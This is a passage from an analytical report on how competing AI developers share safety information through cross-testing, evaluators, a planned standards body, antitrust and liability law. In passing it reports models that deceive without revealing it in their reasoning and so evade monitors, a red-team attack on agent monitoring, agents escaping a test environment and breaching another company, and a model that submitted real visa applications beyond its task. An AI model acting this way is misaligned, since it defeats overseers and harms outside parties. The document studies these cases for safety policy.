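A developer may also dismiss an attack too early because it fails on its current model. The Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests translated into less common languages, such as Guarani, apparently because they did not understand the requests. A developer that received this attack and saw it fail might discard it, only for it to work on the next model with better language skills. Developers should therefore keep the attacks they receive and test them again on each new model.

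Methods for detecting misconduct may carry over less well than attacks. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote out the plan explicitly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception, which made its reasoning harder to interpret. A monitor tuned on o3's reasoning could miss the same misconduct in Claude, so a developer that received one would have to test it on known cases from its own models before relying on it.

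### Documents, code and working side by side

Some safety knowledge remains useful when written down. A jailbreak prompt is already text, and an engineer can try it within minutes. Developers can share test methods as code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adapted Petri, testing software that Anthropic had made public, to build a tool that simulates realistic deployments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the tool simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI could adapt Petri because it already had staff who ran such tests.

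Other knowledge is harder to pass on unless people work together. A tester has to learn how a model normally answers, which refusals are unusual and when a strange result means the test is broken. OpenAI acknowledged that each company's familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult. Its staff could correct many grading errors by reading Claude's answers, but someone from Anthropic might have noticed some of those errors sooner. Similarly, an OpenAI engineer could have told Anthropic which of its tools were unsuited to o3.

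Finding the root cause of an incident usually depends on this second kind of knowledge. A record of the incident shows what the model did, but explaining why may require the training data, the scoring code, earlier versions of the model and the people who remember how they built them. Even Anthropic's staff had not traced the causes of some known problems, and a rival with only a written report would have much less to go on. This is an inference from how developers describe their work, because the published accounts do not measure how often outsiders can find a root cause.

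A root cause can be easy to describe once a developer has found it. Willison (2025) points to a public report in which Anthropic explained three infrastructure faults that had made its models less reliable in August and September 2025. Google's reasoning-penalty fault can be described in one sentence. But each receiving developer still has to work out where the same fault could occur in its own systems, and only its own engineers know those systems well enough to do that.

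Developers could therefore share root causes in writing after the affected company has found them, and work together only on faults that neither can explain alone. Working together would also expose the unwritten skills and talented staff that a rival would most like to acquire, so the companies would have to decide which engineers could talk to each other, and about what.

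## The staff and intermediary bodies that run the exchange

A company can get better at deciding which engineers may talk to a rival, and about what. What it learns may be held in written procedures, by a few experienced people, or by an intermediary body, an organization that collects, filters or passes on information between competing firms. Where this knowledge is held matters because people can leave without having written down all they know, and because a company has little control over what an intermediary knows.

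### Alliance offices and alliance experience

Prashant Kale, Jeffrey Dyer and Harbir Singh studied 1,572 alliances for their 2002 paper *Alliance Capability, Stock Market Response, and Long-Term Alliance Success*. They asked whether each firm had a dedicated alliance function, usually a small office whose staff coordinate the firm's alliances and pass lessons from each one to the managers of the next. They measured success by how far the firm's share price moved from its expected value when it announced an alliance, and by managers' later ratings. Firms with an alliance office did better on both measures, and having the office mattered more than having formed many alliances before.

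In an article for managers a year earlier, the same researchers reported that firms with such an office had a 25% higher long-term success rate and created almost four times as much stock-market value per announcement. The 25% is relative, so if half of all alliances succeed without an office, about 63% would succeed with one. Hewlett-Packard, one of their examples, had turned its experience into a 300-page manual with 60 tools and templates. An AI developer's version might include a template for removing product names from incident logs and a list of who can approve a disclosure.

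Experience helps more with some kinds of alliance than with others. In *Do Firms Learn to Create Value?*, Bharat Anand and Tarun Khanna (2000) used share prices to study more than 2,000 joint ventures and licensing agreements. As firms formed more alliances of each kind, they became much better at creating value from joint ventures, but not from licenses. Among joint ventures, the effect was strongest for research and weakest for marketing. This is probably because research ventures keep raising unforeseen problems, while a license can follow a standard contract.

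Sending a jailbreak through the Frontier Model Forum is more like licensing, and cross-testing is more like a research venture. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably run a second round of cross-testing better than their first, since they now know which of their tests misjudge the other's models. Years of exchanging jailbreak prompts might teach them much less about working together.

In *Alliance Management Capability*, Oliver Schilke and Anthony Goerzen (2010) tried to measure the capability directly, rather than by counting offices or past alliances. They surveyed 204 firms about five activities: coordinating with a partner, coordinating across all of the firm's alliances, learning from partners, spotting new partnerships early, and changing an alliance as conditions change. Firms that scored higher reported better results from their alliances. The scores also explained the benefits of experience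 and of dedicated alliance structures, which suggests that an office helps by changing how people carry out these activities. An AI developer that appointed a head of safety partnerships and changed nothing else would probably gain little.

Much of this evidence depends on managers rating their own work. A manager who believes in the firm's alliance office may rate both the office and the alliances generously, which would link the two even if the office did nothing. Causation could also run the other way, because a firm whose alliances already go well has more reason to open an office. Share prices avoid the first problem, and Kale and his colleagues found that they tended to be consistent with managers' ratings, so the ratings are probably somewhat informative. But a share price on the day of an announcement reflects the profit investors expect.

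Neither measure would work well for a confidential safety exchange. Investors cannot react to a warning they never hear about, and a safety team may correctly say that a rival's warnings were useful without knowing whether they prevented anything.

### The people who deal with outsiders

Cohen and Levinthal discussed "gatekeepers", employees who follow what outsiders know and translate it for their colleagues. AI safety has people like this. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. Its lead authors were Tomek Korbak, then at AISI, and Mikita Balesni, then at the testing group Apollo Research. Their co-authors' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Korbak and Balesni both later joined OpenAI.

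On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

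The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. The two accounts may not conflict on every point, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to say or which channel to use. But the company and its staff disagreed about where the limits were or whether anyone had crossed them.

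METR is an evaluator, not a competitor, so an engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with it has reason to be even more careful with someone at Anthropic. Written limits would help, especially if they named the permitted subjects and a person to ask in doubtful cases. An alliance office could handle both, but a slow approval process might stop the quick, informal questions that von Hippel found so common among steelmakers.

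OpenAI's relationship with METR survived, and about five weeks after the announcement OpenAI named METR as one of its new outside assessors. An agreement between two organizations can outlast the people who handled communication between them, but OpenAI may still have lost some of what those people knew about working with outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the developers

An evaluator that sees a developer's confidential material can report on risks the developer would not describe to a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for letting METR staff work inside the company. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

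Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

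| Intermediary | What it sees | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Its own published reports, with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less than METR, under tighter limits on publication |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within a scope agreed with each one | Independent reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
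| AISI, the UK government institute | Models and other material that developers provide voluntarily | Public research, trend reports and advice on good practice |

These differences affect how useful each intermediary could be to a rival developer. An assessor with a narrow scope can answer the question it was given but may never learn of an unexpected incident, while someone with an employee's access might hear about it in casual conversation. Companies also have the worry Meserole raised, that information they volunteer to government institutes could become public.

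METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows how much an evaluator can convey without publishing the underlying evidence. For one review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark where such nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions.

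In a later case, Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

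METR was thus able to correct the impression that the public version gave only because it had access. But its figure would be more useful to a rival planning its next product than to one fixing a safety fault, because it shows how fast Anthropic is moving and includes no defense that another company could copy. Oxley and Sampson thought partners could hardly hide this kind of relative performance.

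Other researchers also find it hard to build on a conclusion when they can't see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that a model with good scores may only have learned to do well on the tests. An evaluator's verdict might be enough in a mature science, but this field is young, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find out whether the evaluator's method works.

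Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about evaluators' independence as well as about the science. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Pooled funding would also suit an intermediary between competitors, because no single developer could end its work by withholding payment.

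### Whether evaluators carry lessons between developers

METR is well placed to pass lessons from one developer to another. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also had agreements for closer access at two of the four companies since the autumn.

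The most obvious way for information to pass between developers is publication. If METR describes a fault in a public report, every developer can read about it, except for what the affected company redacts. In the pilot, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. That reassures readers about the conclusions, but engineers at other companies may need omitted details that weren't important to those conclusions.

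Another route is the evaluator's own skill. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That employee, or a colleague who had talked to them, would know where to look in another company's monitoring. Ordinary confidentiality terms would stop METR from telling OpenAI what it had found at Anthropic, but could much less easily stop it from designing a better test and running it on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would then learn about its own weakness without necessarily learning that Anthropic had the same one.

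When evaluators use what they learned at one company to test another's system, the second company gets a result about its own system and the first company's details stay private. This may therefore be the best way to pass lessons between close competitors. It works less well for root causes and remedies, because a test can show that a monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage but not why, or how to fix it. No published evidence shows how often evaluators pass on lessons this way, so the argument rests on how testers work and on METR's client list.

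A direct warning would convey more information, but would be hard to make anonymous. If METR had confidential access only at OpenAI and Anthropic, and told OpenAI that "another developer" had found a fault in its scoring code, OpenAI would know it was Anthropic. Even with the four companies in the pilot, each recipient would have only three candidates to consider, and a technical detail might eliminate two. METR could ask the affected company for permission first, or wait until several developers had reported the same fault.

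AISI turns what it learns into general advice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to use three years of testing and research to help developers establish good practice, without seeking to impose requirements. Advice based on several companies' models protects each company better than a warning about a single incident, but it takes longer to write and may lose the details an engineer needs to recognize the fault.

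An intermediary that holds several developers' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A successful attack on a shared evaluator could expose the secrets of every client, rather than those of a single developer.

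### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a body that would set common rules for such work. The idea goes back to July 14, 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the US brokerage industry funds and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says the body would test leading models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own tests, which developers could not train their models to pass.

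The leaders of the three companies wanted slightly different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Others in the industry, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Hassabis's version, Fortune (2026) reported. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations write that within days the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model.

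*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. By late September the companies were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body without government oversight.

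| | Hassabis's July proposal | The plan reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | None |
| Testing | The body tests models with federal agencies and national laboratories | Supports outside testing before release; undecided whether it also tests models itself |
| Models covered | Any above a set level of ability, from any country, open or closed | Standards to be set; Meta and many open-source developers not expected in the first round |
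| Power | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later a condition of sale in the US | Not set out |
| Incidents | Developers work with the body on critical flaws found after release | Rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
| Auditors | Encourages outside auditors | Certifies them |

The incident rules would matter most for sharing because developers lack a common reporting format with the details engineers need, and the Authority could supply one. Public accounts do not specify who would receive the reports. If only the Authority's staff received them, rivals would learn about an incident only when the staff issued a warning. The Authority would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made, which would make it easier to notice when a developer stops keeping them.

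Its relationship with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is unsettled too. Some members of the working group think the Center has too few resources for the testing that new models need, and want to add to its work, but nobody has decided how the two would divide the work.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted a body in operation before the end of 2026. The three companies later aimed for the end of the year or early 2027, and no body appears to have launched publicly by early December. In October, the White House and some of the leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as charting a path to self-regulation.

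### The dispute over the Authority

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute "is over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

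The resource-based view gives his charge a precise meaning. Members of a sharing arrangement can profit by learning from each other, which is a relational rent. They can also profit without exchanging any knowledge, because the rules make it expensive for anyone else to compete. An audit that costs $5 million is a minor expense for Google but could be a serious one for a small developer. Outsiders might find it hard to tell the two kinds of profit apart, since members do better than non-members in both cases.

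Hassabis's proposal partly addresses Gomez's objection. It would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most startups, and any organization whose model reached the required level would count as a frontier developer. The board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. These protections depend on who sets the level and appoints the board, and federal oversight was the main check on both. The September plan dropped that oversight, so Gomez's objection applies more strongly to it than to the original proposal. Gomez also runs a competitor of the three companies, which gives him commercial reasons to oppose rules they write.

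Other critics doubt that the Authority would achieve much. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization. A copy of FINRA without government backing would also lack much of what makes FINRA effective. US law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. An AI developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on certification.

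The founders argue that developers need to cooperate now and that the technology changes too quickly for slower methods. Hassabis wrote that a commercial and geopolitical race was advancing AI faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that a body with technical expertise could keep its tests up to date. He wanted this body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. Industry money would pay for the staff and computing power that large-scale testing requires. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

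There is also a case for independence from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under White House control. This supports a private body, but one that is also independent of the companies. That second condition is a problem for the Authority, because its founders would be among the first developers it judged.

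The choice of staff could make that harder. The working group's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, though the group had not approached everyone on it. Few people understand frontier testing as well as they do. But if Barnes advised the Authority while still running METR, she would help write the rules the Authority used to certify METR and its competitors.

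## Contracts, antitrust law and duties to report

A developer that warns a rival relies on the rival to use the warning only for safety, whichever body passes it on. A contract can help because a court can enforce it. Trust can also help if it is strong enough for the companies to keep their word when a court is unlikely to get involved.

### Contracts and trust

Some researchers have argued that a detailed contract signals suspicion and so encourages the cheating it forbids. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested this idea in their 2002 paper *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* They surveyed managers about information services their companies bought from suppliers. The managers rated how complex and customized each contract was, how much the two firms cooperated and trusted each other, and how satisfied they were with the service.

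Poppo and Zenger found that firms with more complex contracts cooperated more closely, the opposite of what we would expect if contracts replaced trust. Both complex contracts and close cooperation were associated with better results. They explain that a contract limits what either side can gain by cheating, while a close relationship helps both sides handle problems they did not foresee when they wrote the contract. By that account, the Frontier Model Forum's nine permitted uses need not discourage openness among its members. But the survey covered customers and suppliers, who have less to fear from each other than competitors do.

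Prashant Kale, Harbir Singh and Howard Perlmutter studied leakage in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances* (2000), a survey of managers of more than 200 alliances. They measured "relational capital", the trust, respect and friendship between the people who work together in an alliance. Managers who reported more relational capital also said that their firm had learned more from its partner and had better protected its own core knowledge. Firms that settled disputes by solving problems jointly also did better on both measures.

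The second finding is weaker than the first because a manager who has not noticed a leak will report good protection. The production staff who gave away a profitable method in von Hippel's steel study apparently meant no harm. Trust probably protects a firm better against a partner's deliberate misuse than against its own staff's carelessness.

A contract between AI developers would also be hard to enforce in court, because most of the evidence of misuse would be in the recipient's systems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal for voluntary and compulsory disclosure, suggests a financial bond instead. Each developer would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith.

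In the example of the invented developers, with a leakage cost of 1, a company that withholds its information gains 3.0 in a year, 0.8 more than the 2.2 it would gain by sharing. If the others have a one-in-four chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be at least 3.2 (0.8 ÷ 0.25) to offset that gain. It would have to be larger if cheating were harder to detect. The companies would also have to agree on who decides what counts as good faith.

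### Where an exchange becomes an illegal agreement

Even companies that trust each other have to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute on agreements between companies, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even informal, unwritten ones. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The party that sues must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies may then show that it also benefits competition, and the suing party may reply that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

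Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, so it matters what the companies share. When Anthropic sends OpenAI a jailbreak, OpenAI learns nothing about Anthropic's prices, and customers of both companies may get a safer product. Sharing test scores for an unreleased model is riskier, because companies that know each other's plans can more easily avoid competing.

The greatest risk comes when companies agree on what to do about the information they share. Suppose Google tells OpenAI about a dangerous fault. Each company can decide alone to delay its next model without making an agreement, but if they promise each other to delay, they have agreed to limit what customers can buy. Using an intermediary does not remove this risk, because courts can find an agreement among competitors who coordinate through a third party. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier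 AI would carry the same risk if its founders used it to agree on release dates.

American carmakers began a similar program in the 1950s, sharing research and patents on devices that reduce air pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the program to delay those devices, partly by agreeing not to compete in developing them. The companies settled that year. On the resource-based view, such a program can slow progress because a carmaker that must give its rivals every improvement has less to gain from finding one first. An agreement among AI developers to share all their safety remedies could have the same effect, while an agreement to share only faults would leave them competing to fix those faults.

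A good motive does not excuse an agreement that harms competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because, under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, not by whether competition itself is good. Developers who share safety information should therefore be ready to show that the exchange improves their products or leaves competition intact. Arguing that greater safety justifies weaker competition would be much riskier.

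### Guidance and exemptions in late 2026

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies consulted until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the country's largest business lobby.

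Antitrust law is clearer on sharing security information. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of cyber threats, or ways to defend against them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects them from some lawsuits over the sharing. It does not cover price-fixing or other conduct unrelated to security.

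The 2015 law was temporary. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the following month and then extended it to September 30, 2026. Protection after that date depended on another renewal, so a company could not plan a lasting exchange around the law. Its coverage of AI is also uneven. Signs that someone is trying to steal a model fit its terms well, and a jailbreak that defeats a security control may too. A finding that a model deceives its own users probably does not, because nobody is attacking a computer system.

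Companies that do research together can get limited antitrust protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If they notify the two agencies, courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. A joint program to develop tests for deception might qualify. The law does not protect exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing unless the research requires them.

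A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither stops a customer from suing. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

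That debate is mainly about slowing development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Judging by the headline, the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. In September, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

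Officials have been more cautious about safety cooperation in general, which leaves company lawyers without a clear answer. Another report that month, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, quotes a senior US official who wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel in November whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought that guidance, such as a prompt business review letter, would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed weighing safety against competition at all and cited the engineers' case. The Chamber chose the panel and did not publish a full count. Still,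 the respondents who trusted existing law were answering about slowdowns, which restrict competition far more than exchanging jailbreaks does, so their reasoning should apply more strongly to narrow sharing.

### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit over an alleged slowdown in AI development shows how easily talk of safety can become evidence in an antitrust case. On September 18, 2026, four paying users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

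The case concerns a joint decision to slow down, not incident reports or test results. The plaintiffs describe that decision as an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

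Most of the alleged agreement took place in public. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several developers, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

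Amodei wrote that the government could help by giving a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

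The complaint includes no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. To survive an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must state facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The companies can argue that praising a proposal is not the same as promising to carry it out, and that much of what their leaders said was an appeal to the government, which antitrust law generally protects. The plaintiffs would still have to show that an agreement slowed development and that subscribers lost something as a result.

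Antitrust damages can be large because plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose 20 million people each pay $20 a month and a court finds that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for six months. Their total loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million.

No later step in the case appears to have been reported, so its claims remain untested. The lawsuit may affect safety sharing even if it fails. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' communications with each other, possibly including messages sent through the Forum. If an engineer had ended a warning about a dangerous fault with "we should all hold off until this is fixed", that message would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. A company can reduce this risk by having staff report facts without saying what competitors should do about releases.

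Asking for legal permission can also harm a company if a court accepts the plaintiffs' reading of Amodei's request. Companies may then hesitate to ask publicly for the clear rules that would make sharing safer. Talking confidentially with the Justice Department would avoid some of this risk, but the department normally publishes its business review letters.

### When a warning becomes evidence

Apart from antitrust limits on what companies may agree on, liability law affects what they want to have in writing. In a US lawsuit over harm, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company's liability often depends on whether it knew or should have known of a danger and failed to take reasonable care. If it consciously ignored the danger, a court may add punitive damages.

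A written warning from a competitor can help prove that knowledge. Suppose Anthropic tells Google in March that a certain kind of agent deletes files when it meets an obstacle. If Google's agent destroys a customer's records in June, the customer's lawyers will ask who read the warning and what they did about it. Google might have had good reasons to think its own agent was safe, but it would have to explain them in court.

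The sender also takes a risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. These details help engineers, but they also help anyone trying to prove what the company knew. If a company's lawyers direct an investigation in order to give legal advice, the company can often keep it confidential, but it may lose that protection by sending the results to a competitor.

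This risk means that receiving a warning can leave a company worse off. In the invented example, warnings cut a company's chance of an incident from 10% to 7%. At a cost of 100 per incident, its expected loss from its own incidents falls from 10 to 7. But if having the warnings on file raised the cost of each incident above about 143, the expected loss would exceed 10, and the company would be better off without them. This exaggerates the danger, because a warning would make a case much worse only if it concerned the fault that caused the harm and the company had handled it badly.

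A developer that refuses to receive warnings could also face liability. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners liable, even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, because a careful company would have provided them. A court could similarly find that a careful AI developer would have joined an available warning system. A developer that joins and responds quickly to warnings would also have a record of its care to show a jury.

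A company could therefore log each warning, assign someone to assess it, and record why it did or did not act. That takes staff, and it would be hard to do well if many of the warnings were vague. Liability gives companies another reason to keep the exchange narrow and to send warnings that a recipient can test.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a legal safe harbor that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. US aviation has long relied on similar protections. A safe harbor that also covered liability for the incident itself could leave injured people without compensation. A narrower one could keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts from the company's logs.

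### The Hugging Face breach and the limits of existing duties

The law could also make companies share more. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, uses the breach to test existing reporting duties. A limited, voluntary investigation of the breach produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered.

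California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent can therefore break into another company without its developer having to report it under SB 53.

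OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to GovAI, the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A rival might therefore learn nothing from a report that complied with the law.

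The voluntary lessons do not seem to have been enough for OpenAI itself. About a week after GovAI's brief, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure testing environment and that the company was pausing training a second time. Fortune's report does not establish that the two escapes had the same cause, and a mandatory investigation might not have prevented the second.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House's response

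The White House began with voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

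Ten days later Anthropic disclosed several incidents from its own testing. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

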